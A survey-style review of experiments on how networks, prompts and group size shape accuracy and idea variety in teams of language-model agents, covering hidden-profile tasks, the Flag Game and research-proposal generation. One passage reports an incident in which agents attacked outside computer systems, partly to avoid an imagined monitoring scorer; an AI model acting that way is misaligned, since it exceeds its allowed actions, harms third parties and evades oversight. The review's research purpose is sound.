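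The agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves, so 16 agents learned no more from that move than one would have. He and colleagues then repeated the games with one extra sentence in the first prompt, telling each agent to pick its first point at random. This raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, while the choice of network changed it by less than 3 points.

With random starts, groups on networks with shorter paths earned more, as human groups had. Each extra step in average path length was associated with 1.4 fewer points (p = 0.003). With the original prompt, path length had no detectable effect. The human result therefore appeared only after the experimenters added variety that human groups already have. Neither version supported Lazer and Friedman's prediction that slower networks would do better on more rugged landscapes. Every agent had three neighbours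 on all eight networks, so the experiment did not test the effect of the number of connections.

The human evidence is not very strong. When He and colleagues reanalysed 232 of the original games, they found 4.65 fewer points for each extra step, with a p-value of 0.01. When they averaged the games on each network and compared the eight averages, the p-value rose to 0.08.

The agents also converged more completely than people. By the last round, two agents' choices were typically two or three grid cells apart, compared with ten for people. Path length no longer affected payoffs by then. He and colleagues counted a choice as copying if it fell within three cells of a neighbour's previous choice. By this measure, agents with random starts copied 86% of the time and people 54%. The measure probably overstates imitation, since agents that have already reached the same peak count as copying one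 another whenever they stay there.

Copying more often was also less correlated with earning more among agents (0.42 with random starts and 0.25 with the original prompt) than among people (0.69). Standard search algorithms with access to the same information found a point worth at least 99 in more than 90% of games. The agents did so in 62% to 76% of games with random starts and in 25% to 54% without. Much of the groups' weakness therefore came from how the agents searched, and a better network could do little to correct that. The study covers only one model and one basic prompt, so other models may start or search differently.

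### A ring that preserved the least variety

In *The Weight of Teamwork*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested teams on a task closer to science, in which agents had to find the formula behind a set of measurements. Five agents running on Qwen2.5-7B worked on each of 100 problems for ten rounds. They either worked independently or saw one another's proposals through a ring, a star or a complete network. The researchers then picked the formula that best fitted the data the agents had seen and scored it on new data.

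The score is the negative base-10 logarithm of the prediction error, so a drop of 0.3 means the error roughly doubles. The table shows the average difference from independent agents, with 95% confidence intervals. Formulas that differ only in their numerical constants count as one.

| Arrangement | Distinct formulas per problem (median) | Problems where one formula made up at least 80% of proposals | Difference in score |
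|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8.5 | 0 | – |
| Complete | 7 | 46 | +0.10 (−0.08 to +0.34) |
| Star | 5 | 56 | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.13) |
| Ring | 2 | 72 | −0.33 (−0.49 to −0.18) |

The ring had the fewest connections of the three networks and preserved the least variety, the opposite of what Lazer and Friedman's model predicts. The timing of the messages may explain this. Agents on the ring answered one after another, and each read the latest answer of the agent before it, so one formula could travel around the whole group in a single round. Agents in the complete network answered simultaneously, using proposals from the previous round. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that connections and timing varied together, so the result doesn't show that rings are bad in general. The difference was also small on most problems, with a median of 0.01.

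The results also depended on how the researchers chose the final answer. When they selected the best-fitting formula from the last round instead of all ten rounds, the complete network scored 0.75 lower than independent agents. This may be because the connected agents ended with similar proposals, which left less to choose from. Keeping a record of every proposal protects a team from losing a good idea, whatever its network.

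The largest gain came from splitting the same number of model calls among more independent agents. Ten agents with five calls each scored 0.70 higher than one agent with 50. Even so, their formulas beat guessing the average value on only 38 of the 100 problems, so this model was poor at the task. Teams using the newer GPT-5.6 Terra also scored lower when communicating on the ring than when working independently, by 1.18 on average over 41 problems. The results for the star and complete networks were too imprecise to tell whether communication helped.

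In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten Qwen2.5-7B agents repeatedly chose among options with unknown rewards. Groups tended to earn more when agents could observe more of their peers, but with 40 connections, who observed whom made almost no difference.

This is a limited test of the trade-off, because the agents could see which options their peers had chosen but not the rewards those options had produced. The researchers also gave less weight to later rewards, which favours groups that settle early. A reward in the last of 20 rounds counted only 38% as much as one in the first.

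These experiments give little support to the advice in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review that recommends moderately sparse networks for both people and AI agents. Shi and colleagues found no reliable difference in score between complete networks and independent work, and He and colleagues kept the number of connections constant.

### Sharing failures and dividing the search

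In Lazer and Friedman's model, communication narrows the search because agents copy successes. News of a failure can instead widen the search by freeing other agents to look elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues explain, in the theory behind their experiments with 40 agents, that the usefulness of this news depends on the problem. A wrong password rules out only itself, so sharing it just saves other agents from trying it. When agents are looking for a faulty combination of software settings, ruling out one setting eliminates every combination that contains it. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, extra agents can't speed up the search.

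Agents can still lose this advantage by making the same choices. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna agents reason for longer, the average number of different components they tested fell from 25.5 to 11.3 in the aircraft-software task and from 14.2 to 8.8 in a physics task. Individual agents were still at least as likely to finish the search. Each agent's choice may have been more sensible, but the group explored less, much as He and colleagues' agents did when they all started at the centre. Agents also tended to test a narrower range of candidates at lower sampling temperatures, although the effect on the group's search varied between models and tasks.

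Explicit instructions can keep agents from duplicating one another. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 25 puzzle games without being given the rules. Agents on the same team shared a log of their findings. The prompt instructed each agent to claim a different approach, to adopt a teammate's approach only after it produced a clearly better result, and even then to keep one variation of its own.

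Teams of five completed 8.0% of the games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents. Independent agents did better until each had produced about 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In Lazer and Friedman's simulations, by contrast, the better-connected groups led early and fell behind later. The instructions may explain this difference, since they made agents spend effort on coordination at first and later kept them from all copying the same success. Park and colleagues introduced communication and the instructions together, so their comparison can't separate the two effects.

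### Lock-in on early hiring successes

The closest parallel between people and AI agents comes from a simulated job market in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning* (Gao and Bai, 2025). Ten managers repeatedly hired from ten groups of candidates and saw either only their own hires' success or failure or everyone's. In one version of the market, one group was better than the rest, and in the other, all ten were equally good.

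The managers were simulated learners, GPT-4o agents or people. The simulated learners counted each group's successes and failures, randomly drew a plausible success rate for each group, and hired from the group with the highest draw. Gao and Bai measured inequality by the entropy of the hires, which falls as hiring concentrates in a few groups.

| Managers | Rounds | Gain in successful hires from sharing, one group better | Fall in entropy from sharing, all groups equal |
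|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated learners | 1,000 | 2.1% | 11% |
| GPT-4o agents | 200 | 4.75% | 58% |
| People | 50 | 17% | 49% |

When one group was better, sharing results helped all three kinds of manager. When the groups were equal, sharing made a few chance successes visible to everyone, and the managers hired mostly from whichever group had been lucky. GPT-4o agents that shared results made about 80% of their hires from a single group. When the managers were people, one group received more than half of the final-round hires in over 78% of trials.

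The managers saw one another's full results, so their herding didn't come from missing information. In the more familiar kind of herding, people see what others decided but not the evidence behind it. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Interacting LLMA. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, report that language-model agents learning one after another also end up making identical decisions.

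Gao and Bai's result is about fairness more than lost performance. When all groups are equally good, concentrating on one of them does not hurt the managers' performance, but it is clearly bad for the other candidates. When one group was better, sharing helped the managers find it, whereas in Zollman's model sharing can make a community abandon the better method. A later version of the paper, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, finds the same two effects among hiring professionals and attributes the difference between them to how clearly the options differ. This fits Rosenstock and colleagues' finding that sparse networks help only when the options are hard to tell apart.

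The entropy figures may also exaggerate the effect of sharing. They combine the hires of all ten managers, so the total would still look even if each isolated manager had settled on a different group. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that models can form new biases through their own exploration, so a manager could develop such a preference without peers. Newer agents might also explore more than GPT-4o, an old model that handled the raw numbers so poorly that Gao and Bai's software gave it summaries of the evidence.

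### The case for diverse AI teams

The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo draw on work by Lazer and Friedman and by Zollman to argue that deep breakthroughs will come from teams of AI agents that reason differently rather than from a single superintelligent agent. Such a team would try more hypotheses and pursue unpopular ones for longer. It could also combine cautious agents with speculative ones, whereas a single agent has to compromise between caution and speculation. They expect this approach to suit AI particularly well because disagreement doesn't cause personal friction among agents as it does among people.

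They propose three sources of variety: random sampling, different personas, and models with different training data or designs. They also suggest letting groups work separately and publish finished results for others to check, an arrangement similar to Derex and Boyd's partially connected groups. A risky idea could then develop before a cautious manager had a chance to reject it.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on models and historical cases, not on experiments with AI teams. It also assumes that Zollman's effect is more general than Rosenstock and colleagues found. The first two sources of variety look weak. Li and Hai found that repeated samples from one model tend to fail on the same cases. Even different models share many mistakes. Singer and Garzino Demo concede that a model asked to criticize itself keeps its blind spots, but they expect personas to provide much of the benefit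 of different reasoners.

It is easier to make agents search in different places than to give them different knowledge. Park and colleagues varied the search by instructing agents to claim different approaches, and He and colleagues did so with one sentence. Both used copies of a single model. A test of Singer and Garzino Demo's proposal would therefore need to compare mixed teams with equally capable copies that start in different places, because comparing them with copies that all start in the same place would make mixing models look more useful than it is.

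## When each agent holds a different piece of the evidence

Copies of one model can hold different evidence if each reads a different document. Together they may have enough evidence to answer a question that none could answer alone. To use it, they have to share what they have and act on what the others share, but groups of people and of AI agents often fail to do this.

### Facts that only one member knows

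Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example. Three people must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing, so A is the better choice. Everyone knows the four facts for B and one of the facts for A. Each person also knows two of the other six.

| | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
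| Each member knows | 3 | 4 |
| The group knows | 7 | 4 |

All three members therefore start out preferring B, although they would choose A if they pooled their facts. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

Discussion tends not to correct the mistake because a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each member of a group of three mentions any given fact they know 40% of the time, the group will hear a shared fact 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³) and an unshared one 40% of the time. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

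Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. When every student read the full profiles, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. In 38 other groups, each student's version left out most of the best candidate's strengths, though the group together had all of them. Only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate, even though the students had been warned that members might have different information.

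### AI groups with divided facts

Anthropic ran a similar test in August 2026. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two investments, and then voted. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option almost every time. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose it about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models chose it only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random choice.

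Telling agents to trust one another more could make them too ready to believe false reports. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent relied on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A general instruction to be more trusting would therefore improve results on hidden-profile tasks, where agents go wrong by ignoring a lone dissenter, but worsen them in the scout test, where agents go wrong by believing one. An instruction to be more sceptical would have the reverse effect.

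*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on the 65 hidden-profile tasks in HiddenBench. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate. One knows that the river is almost level with the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Agents can rule out West City only by combining the two facts. Across all tasks and models, accuracy was 30.1% after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts.

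The agents could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 agents were right 3.7% of the time after an ordinary discussion, but 92.6% of the time when each agent's first message had to include everything it knew. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 17.3% and 98.2%. A prompt that only asked GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was less effective, and they were right 46.7% of the time on three tasks.

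A simple agenda also helped. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarized the evidence and voted. This raised accuracy on the 18 tasks to 80% for GPT-4.1 and 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the agents weren't told that they had different information.

Assigning one agent to dissent was less reliable. When Li and colleagues told one of four agents to be adversarial, accuracy rose from 23% to 49% for GPT-4.1 but fell from 89% to 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the tasks differed between group sizes and most sizes had only five to seven tasks.

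The results differ on whether better models solve the problem. Anthropic found that more capable Claude models did better, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did.

In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) ran the discussion with software that tracks the agents' stated confidence and disagreements, then chooses the next speaker and question. For example, it may ask the agent that has spoken least for a new fact. On HiddenBench, this raised average accuracy across 12 models to 83%, from 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 43% to 100%, above the 95% it scored when every agent had all the facts but couldn't discuss them.

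The software tries out several possible questions at each step and compares the results, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. But the large effects of forced disclosure and a simple agenda suggest that the agents' main weakness is exchanging facts rather than reasoning about them.

### When a correct minority can grow

An agent may also have the right answer but give the majority's instead. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives how often this can happen before a group can no longer correct itself. The paper distinguishes an agent's public answer from its private one, which the researchers measure by asking the same question and telling the agent that nobody will see the reply.

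Suppose nearly all the agents are wrong. An agent with the right answer states the majority's answer instead with probability c, and when it does so, it adopts that answer privately with probability a. If it states its own answer, other agents may reconsider. The number γ is the net effect of this open disagreement: the rate at which it turns wrong answers into right ones, minus the rate at which it does the reverse. In each round, the number of agents that are privately right is multiplied by about

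1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The correct minority grows if (1 − c)γ is larger than ca, which means that c must be below

c\* = γ/(γ + a).

For example, if a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the critical rate c\* is 0.55. The correct minority grows by about 16% per round when agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time, and shrinks by about 17% per round when they hide it 70% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models. On their hidden-profile task, groups gained less from discussion the further c was above c\*. Agents stated their disagreement more often when instructed to answer honestly. Turning reasoning off also helped, because agents then adopted the majority's answer less often. Agents that reasoned tended to share only facts that supported their own choice. As a result, groups using the weaker GPT-4o-mini more often collected enough evidence to find the answer, although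 they used it less well.

When agents always had to state their private answers, only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, gained more from discussion. The other three had already been giving the same answers in public and in private. The formula underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority, because it counts dissenters but doesn't account for the facts they reveal.

### The Flag Game

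In a hidden profile, the experimenter arranges the shared facts to mislead. In Pavlova and Tanaka's Flag Game, chance decides who gets useful evidence. The hidden flag is one of 28 with stripes or triangles, and each agent sees a randomly placed rectangle covering a sixteenth of it. That piece may identify the country, fit several countries or suggest the wrong one. The agents communicate in one of three ways:

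- **Pairwise:** a random speaker gives a random listener its guess and a one-sentence reason. Agents remember the last eight messages they heard.
- **Broadcast:** in each round, every agent sees all the others' current guesses.
- **Manager:** a manager that sees no part of the flag reads all the reports and decides.

In the pairwise version with GPT-4o agents, accuracy was highest in groups of 16. Accuracy here is the average share of agents that ended on the right country. The table shows how the games ended, with ranges covering the cut-offs that Pavlova and Tanaka tried for consensus and polarization.

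| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Polarization | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% | 0–11% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% | 0–32% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% | 0–29% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–60% | 0–5% |

Groups of 4 and 16 agreed on the right country equally often. The groups of 16 were more accurate because they rarely agreed on a wrong country, and at least some of their members were usually right. Still larger groups agreed on the right country less often and split more often.

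Each row represents about 40 games. Wrong consensus disappears, a change too large to be chance, but correct consensus falls by only about five games between 16 and 128 agents. The peak at 16 is therefore less certain than the change from wrong consensus to polarization.

### Changing the prompt, the team and the evidence

In broadcast groups of eight, accuracy rose from 54% to 81% as the prompts went from calling other agents' guesses weak evidence to calling them strong evidence. In pairwise groups of 16, accuracy was highest when the prompt gave other agents' messages only somewhat more weight than the agent's own piece of the flag, and it fell when the prompt gave them more. Deferring to others is riskier when an agent hears from only a few of them, because it can't easily tell whether they are typical of the group.

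The most accurate broadcast teams combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. When agents worked alone, the two models were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong answers usually fitted its piece of evidence, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country that its piece ruled out. But GPT-5.4 was better at using messages from other agents. If its piece was ambiguous and the others named a country that didn't fit it, GPT-5.4 often looked for a third country that did.

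Neither model was better in every role. Teams made up only of GPT-4o agents did better than teams of GPT-5.4 agents in the pairwise game but worse in the broadcast game. As managers, GPT-5.4 agents were right 57% of the time and GPT-4o agents about 48%.

Pavlova and Tanaka also tested how far one agent's evidence could spread in a game with eight agents and the German flag. To find the agent whose evidence would matter most, they scored each one by multiplying two numbers: how much a more informative piece would improve its own guess, and how early its messages could reach the others. Giving such a piece to the agent with the highest score raised the share of agents naming Germany from 25% to 100%.

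The score was less useful for ranking the other agents. Giving the piece to the agent with the third-highest score raised accuracy by only 13 points, while giving it to the one with the fifth-highest raised it by 50. The effect was weaker in larger groups, even when the researchers replaced the same proportion of pieces. Over ten runs, accuracy rose by an average of 40 points when one agent in a group of eight received the informative piece, but by about 17 points when 16 agents in a group of 128 did.

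### Why small groups agree and large groups split

The theory of the Flag Game reduces the choice to the true country and one rival. Some agents have a piece that clearly points to the true country, and others have one that clearly points to the rival. Their evidence makes both groups behave like committed agents, who keep their answers whatever they hear. The remaining agents have ambiguous pieces and copy randomly chosen speakers.

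A test of single agents partly supports this assumption. Each agent received a piece of evidence that fitted only one country, along with eight messages, some or all of which named a different country. Agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to their evidence, but agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned theirs more often as more messages contradicted it.

Let a_T be the chance that an agent's piece of evidence points to the truth and a_R the chance that it points to the rival. In a group of N agents, the chance that no agent has evidence for the truth is (1 − a_T)ᴺ, and the chance that none has evidence for the rival is (1 − a_R)ᴺ. Pavlova and Tanaka illustrate the theory with an a_T of about 0.29 and an a_R of about 0.16. In a group of four, the chance that no agent has evidence for the truth is then 0.71⁴, or about 25%, and the chance that none has evidence for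 the rival is 0.84⁴, or about 50%. In a group of 16, these chances fall to 0.4% and 6%.

The same numbers give the chance of each combination of evidence:

| Evidence in the group | 4 agents | 16 agents | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that is decisive | 9% | almost 0% | agreement by drift, on either country |
| Only for the truth | 41% | 6% | agreement on the truth |
| Only for the rival | 16% | 0.4% | agreement on the rival |
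| For both | 34% | 93% | no lasting unanimity |

When a group has both kinds of evidence, neither side can persuade the other, and the agents with ambiguous pieces keep hearing both answers. Large groups therefore rarely agree on the wrong country, but they also struggle to agree on the right one. A very uneven split can still count as consensus under the 85% cut-off.

This alone doesn't explain why accuracy peaks. If the agents with ambiguous pieces copy both answers equally readily, the expected share of agents that end up right is

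[a_T/(a_T + a_R)] × (1 − a₀ᴺ) + ½ a₀ᴺ,

where a₀ is the chance of an ambiguous piece, here 0.55. The expected share is 63% in groups of 4 and 64% in groups of 16, and it never falls as the group grows. A larger group changes how the right answers are distributed. Small groups often end up entirely right or entirely wrong, whereas large groups tend to have a majority on the right side and a minority on the wrong one.

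To reproduce the peak, Pavlova and Tanaka let agents with ambiguous pieces accept one answer more readily than the other. They also estimate the balance of evidence separately for each game by asking a model to choose between the two countries 50 times for each piece. With the bias but a fixed balance of evidence, predicted accuracy still has no peak. When they use each game's own balance in the theory and average the results, predicted accuracy is highest at 32 agents, fairly close to the observed 16.

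The peak therefore depends on how the evidence varied between games, and chance differences between the games at each size may have contributed. The bias is also hard to interpret, because Pavlova and Tanaka say it pushes undecided agents toward the rival when the two sides have similar amounts of evidence, but the value they chose makes agents accept the truth more readily. The theory explains more convincingly why wrong consensus gives way to polarization.

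### Whether a split is safer than a false agreement

Pavlova and Tanaka's theory partly supports their view that a split, which can leave some agents with the right answer, is less dangerous than a wrong consensus. With the illustrative values and no bias, about 21% of groups of four end up unanimously wrong. Groups of 128 almost never do, and on average about 64% of their members are right, so a final majority vote would usually give the correct answer. But if misleading evidence is more common than good evidence, the majority in a large group will usually be wrong.

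A split also doesn't guarantee that anyone has the right answer. The Flag Game counts any two large camps as polarization, even if both are wrong. Stasser and Titus gave some student groups information that split their members between the two weaker candidates, expecting the disagreement to bring out more facts. Of these groups, 12% chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of those whose information consistently favoured one weaker candidate, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Every group with partial profiles that chose the best candidate had at least two members who had preferred that candidate from the start.

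Even when one camp is right, identifying it can be hard. The managers in the Flag Game could read the agents' guesses and reasons but could not see the flag, and the better model succeeded only 57% of the time.

A wrong consensus isn't always final. A group can't correct itself if none of its agents ever had evidence for the truth, but in a hidden profile, the agents still have the decisive facts after they agree on the wrong option. Li and colleagues' forced disclosure shows how much those facts can help once shared.

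Agreement can still be the more worrying sign. Pavlova and Tanaka describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. A few agents had wrongly concluded from a paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify certain solutions. The belief spread through a message board, and the agents' desire to avoid this imagined monitoring helped motivate the attack. No agent knew how the scorer worked, so disagreement wouldn't have given them the answer, but it might have made them slower to act on a guess.

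Keeping agents apart to preserve disagreement also has a drawback. In *Learning Whom to Trust*, Bontemps and Banerjee (2026) simulated communities of agents that were simple learning programs, not language models. Confident agents had more influence. Weak contact between communities kept them divided, while strong influence could lock everyone into an early mistake. With moderate influence, the agents corrected early mistakes faster and agreed on the better option.

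## Open-ended idea generation

When agents write research proposals, stories or product ideas, there is no hidden fact to find, and a group that produces fifty versions of one good idea has wasted most of its effort. Psychologists have long doubted that conversation helps people with such tasks. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which people who brainstormed in groups did worse than people working alone, partly because they couldn't think of new ideas while listening to others. An AI agent loses nothing by waiting its turn, but every message it reads enters its context and can influence what it writes next.

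### Five kinds of research team

Chen and colleagues generated over 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics in AI. In a typical session, three agents running on DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic for four rounds, and in the fifth round one of them wrote a proposal with a hypothesis, a method and a plan for experiments. The researchers compared five kinds of team and ran 50 separate sessions per topic for each kind.

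The table gives two Vendi scores for each team type. The pooled score covers its proposals on all 20 topics together. The other is the average of 20 separate scores, each covering the 50 proposals on one topic. DeepSeek-V3 also rated the quality of 60 proposals from each team type.

| Team | Pooled Vendi score | Vendi score within a topic | Quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 |
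| Senior leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 |
| Senior researchers without separate roles | 5.57 | 3.09 | 7.95 |
| Experts in AI, biology and medicine | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the pooled scores that junior peers explore most widely and that authority narrows the range of ideas. The scores within a topic support this only in part. Teams with a leader drop from second place to fourth, and senior researchers without separate roles move from fourth to first. (The paper's figures for the senior researchers conflict. Several tests give about 3.1, but a comparison with mixed-model teams implies 1.66.)

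Two further tests kept the discussion format fixed and varied the agents' seniority. In both, senior peers produced more varied proposals within a topic than junior peers did (3.13 versus 2.24 in one test, 3.02 versus 2.89 in the other). The researchers therefore argue that expertise reduces variety only when combined with a hierarchy or a division of roles.

The prompts suggest a simpler explanation for the interdisciplinary teams' result. Whatever the topic, each team consisted of an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher. "Clinical", "biological" and "bio-inspired" were among the ten most common words in their titles across all 20 topics. If the teams add a medical application to both a robotics proposal and an optimization proposal, the two become more alike and the pooled score falls. Teams of experts from other fields might have scored differently.

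The evidence on leaders is more direct. In about 61% of sessions with a leader, collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on..." or "Excellent point...", and they opened with an objection in fewer than 1%. Their messages were also more similar to the leader's opening message (a mean similarity of 0.63) than junior peers' messages were to the first speaker's (0.44). However, the leader's prompt included an instruction to assign each collaborator a part of the topic, so some of this similarity comes from following instructions. Junior peers also wrote over three times as much per session as collaborators, which gave them more opportunity to drift from the opening message.

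### Novel ideas and varied ideas

The interdisciplinary teams' proposals were the least varied but were rated the most novel, at 8.02 out of 10 against 6.48 for the junior peers. They were also rated less workable, at 6.42 against 7.95. The same model wrote and rated the proposals, and the study's human experts judged only diversity, so the small differences in overall quality deserve little weight.

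*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) compared 4,541 ideas from AI teams with 341 from human teams on six tasks. The AI teams' ideas scored 1.5 standard deviations higher for creativity, a very large difference. The advantage came from novelty, while the ideas were about as useful as the human ones. Higher average novelty doesn't by itself show that the AI teams' ideas differed from one another, because an idea can be novel compared with what people usually suggest and still be the same idea that every other session produced.

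### Larger groups

Chen and colleagues report that adding agents brings rapidly diminishing returns. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47.

Most of this fall comes from dividing the score by the number of agents. Each session produced one proposal however many agents took part, and the score measures variety among 50 of these proposals. The score rose from 3.09 with three agents to 3.32 with seven, and it increased on 17 of the 20 topics. If it had stayed at 3.09, dividing it by seven would still have given 0.44. The result shows that four more agents per session add very little variety to the pool, but it doesn't show that each agent in a larger group contributes fewer ideas to the discussion.

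### Blind first drafts and subgroups

Managers of human groups often ask people to write down their ideas alone before discussing them, a procedure called the nominal group technique. Chen and colleagues gave agents a blind first round of this kind, which made the ideas more varied at the start of the discussion. The paper recommends this round as a way to preserve independence.

The finished proposals don't support this recommendation. The table compares blind drafting with a format in which every agent read the whole conversation from the beginning.

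| Team | Vendi score, everyone reads everything | Vendi score, blind first drafts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, senior researchers | 3.13 | 2.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3, PhD students | 2.24 | 2.20 |
| GPT-5.1, interdisciplinary experts | 2.82 | 2.53 |

With the senior researchers, blind drafting lowered variety on all 20 topics. With GPT-5.1, it scored higher than the study's standard discussion format (1.66) but lower than full visibility. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's general claim that dense communication speeds up convergence.

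One possible reason is that copies of a model tend to write similar first drafts in every session. Three blind drafts may differ from one another but still match the three drafts that other sessions start with. In an open discussion, whatever the first speaker happens to say can lead each session in a different direction. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blind drafting, though, because the blind format also had one fewer round of open discussion and kept the leader out of two of the rounds.

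Subgroups limit contact throughout the discussion. In each round, the software randomly divided the agents into small groups whose members saw only one another's messages. At the end, a leader read the last few rounds and wrote the proposal. In the second half of the discussion, subgroups had the highest share of messages that a language model rated as clear criticism or a new direction. The variety of their ideas also declined early but recovered midway. This is evidence of livelier discussion, but not necessarily of more varied proposals. With another model, o1-mini, subgroups reduced the variety of the proposals.

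### A thousand rounds without a topic

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer conversations between three copies of a model. The researchers told the agents that they existed in an infinite space without rules and could do whatever they wanted, alone or together, and gave them no topic, goal or outside information. The agents could see recent messages and retrieve older ones from a memory. The researchers ran three conversations of 1,000 rounds with each of five models: Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-4-mini.

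Kong and colleagues tracked how the meaning of a conversation changed by splitting it into blocks of ten rounds, embedding each block and measuring its cosine distance from the first. The distance grew early on and then levelled off, averaging only 0.19 over the last 500 rounds. This suggests that the conversations settled close to where they began, although the figure isn't comparable with distances between single answers, because embedding a long block blurs the differences between individual messages.

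Vocabulary kept growing in the meantime, with new words still appearing in the last 200 rounds. After 500 rounds, an average conversation had used about 3,570 different words. Any long text accumulates new words, though, and random draws with the same word frequencies would have produced about 3,380. Someone who judged the conversations by their wording would have missed that their subject had stopped changing.

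A conversation can stay near its starting point without narrowing if it covers that area more fully over time. Kong and colleagues therefore also measured the variety within equal amounts of text. A Vendi score scaled to a maximum of 1 fell from 0.716 in the first third of the conversation to 0.696 in the last third, a decline of only 3%. With a separate method, which infers topics from words that occur together, the effective number of topics per block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. Both measures show narrowing, but they differ greatly in how much.

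The lack of a topic may have contributed. Phi-4's conversations, for example, centered on clarifying tasks and giving feedback, as a model trained as an assistant might do when it has no task.

### The comparison with Reddit

To find out whether people also stay close to their starting point, Kong and colleagues gave groups of three agents six questions from Reddit. They compared equal amounts of text from the agents' discussions and the human threads.

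| | Human threads | AI discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the opening passage | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Scaled Vendi score | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The human discussions ranged more widely than the models' on all six questions. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the human discussions, with a mean distance of 0.43 from its starting point, while the newer GPT-5.6 Luna moved the least, at 0.28.

A Reddit thread has many more than three contributors, and they are different people, not copies of one person. Adjusting for the number of contributors shrank the gap in the Vendi score from 0.31 to 0.23 and the gap in distance from 0.14 to 0.13. The adjustment can't correct for the many commenters who answer the original question without reading the rest of the thread, which makes a thread partly a collection of independent answers. A fairer human comparison would be three people who had to keep talking to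 one another.

### More words, less variety of meaning

In Kong and colleagues' experiments, the clearest case of noise without diversity came from raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model less predictable. When they raised it from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of Phi-4's conversations grew about 36-fold and that of GPT-4-mini's about 21-fold, but the variety of meaning fell sharply, both within and between conversations.

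| Model | Distance from the start, temperature 0 → 2 | Distance between runs, temperature 0 → 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.45 → 0.02 |
| GPT-4-mini | 0.11 → 0.03 | 0.27 → 0.04 |

The extra words result from how temperature works. At temperature T, the software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one sensible next word has a probability of 90%, and 1,000 unsuitable words share the other 10%, or 0.01% each. At a temperature of 2, each probability is replaced by its square root before rescaling. The sensible word's share then falls to about 9%, and the unsuitable words together get 91%. The model has mostly lost the ability to finish a sentence rather than found a new idea, and Phi-4's output at this temperature was a jumble of word fragments, names and bits of computer code.

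Long jumbles of random words differ little in overall meaning, probably because the effects of individual words on the embedding average out. The first block is already a jumble, so later jumbled blocks can't move far from it. To develop a new line of thought, agents must write something coherent enough for the next message to build on.

Raising the temperature did not always reduce variety. Within conversations, moderate temperatures generally gave the most movement, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna showed no statistically reliable loss at a temperature of 2. Chen and colleagues tested a narrower range and found that proposals were more varied at both 0.3 and 1.0 than at 0.7, which may be because the sessions at 0.7 came from an earlier batch. At all three temperatures, teams with a leader produced less varied proposals than senior researchers without separate roles.

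Separate conversations still differed at a temperature of 0 because each run gave the agents different random names and identifiers. Even a trivial difference at the start can change the course of a long exchange.

### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

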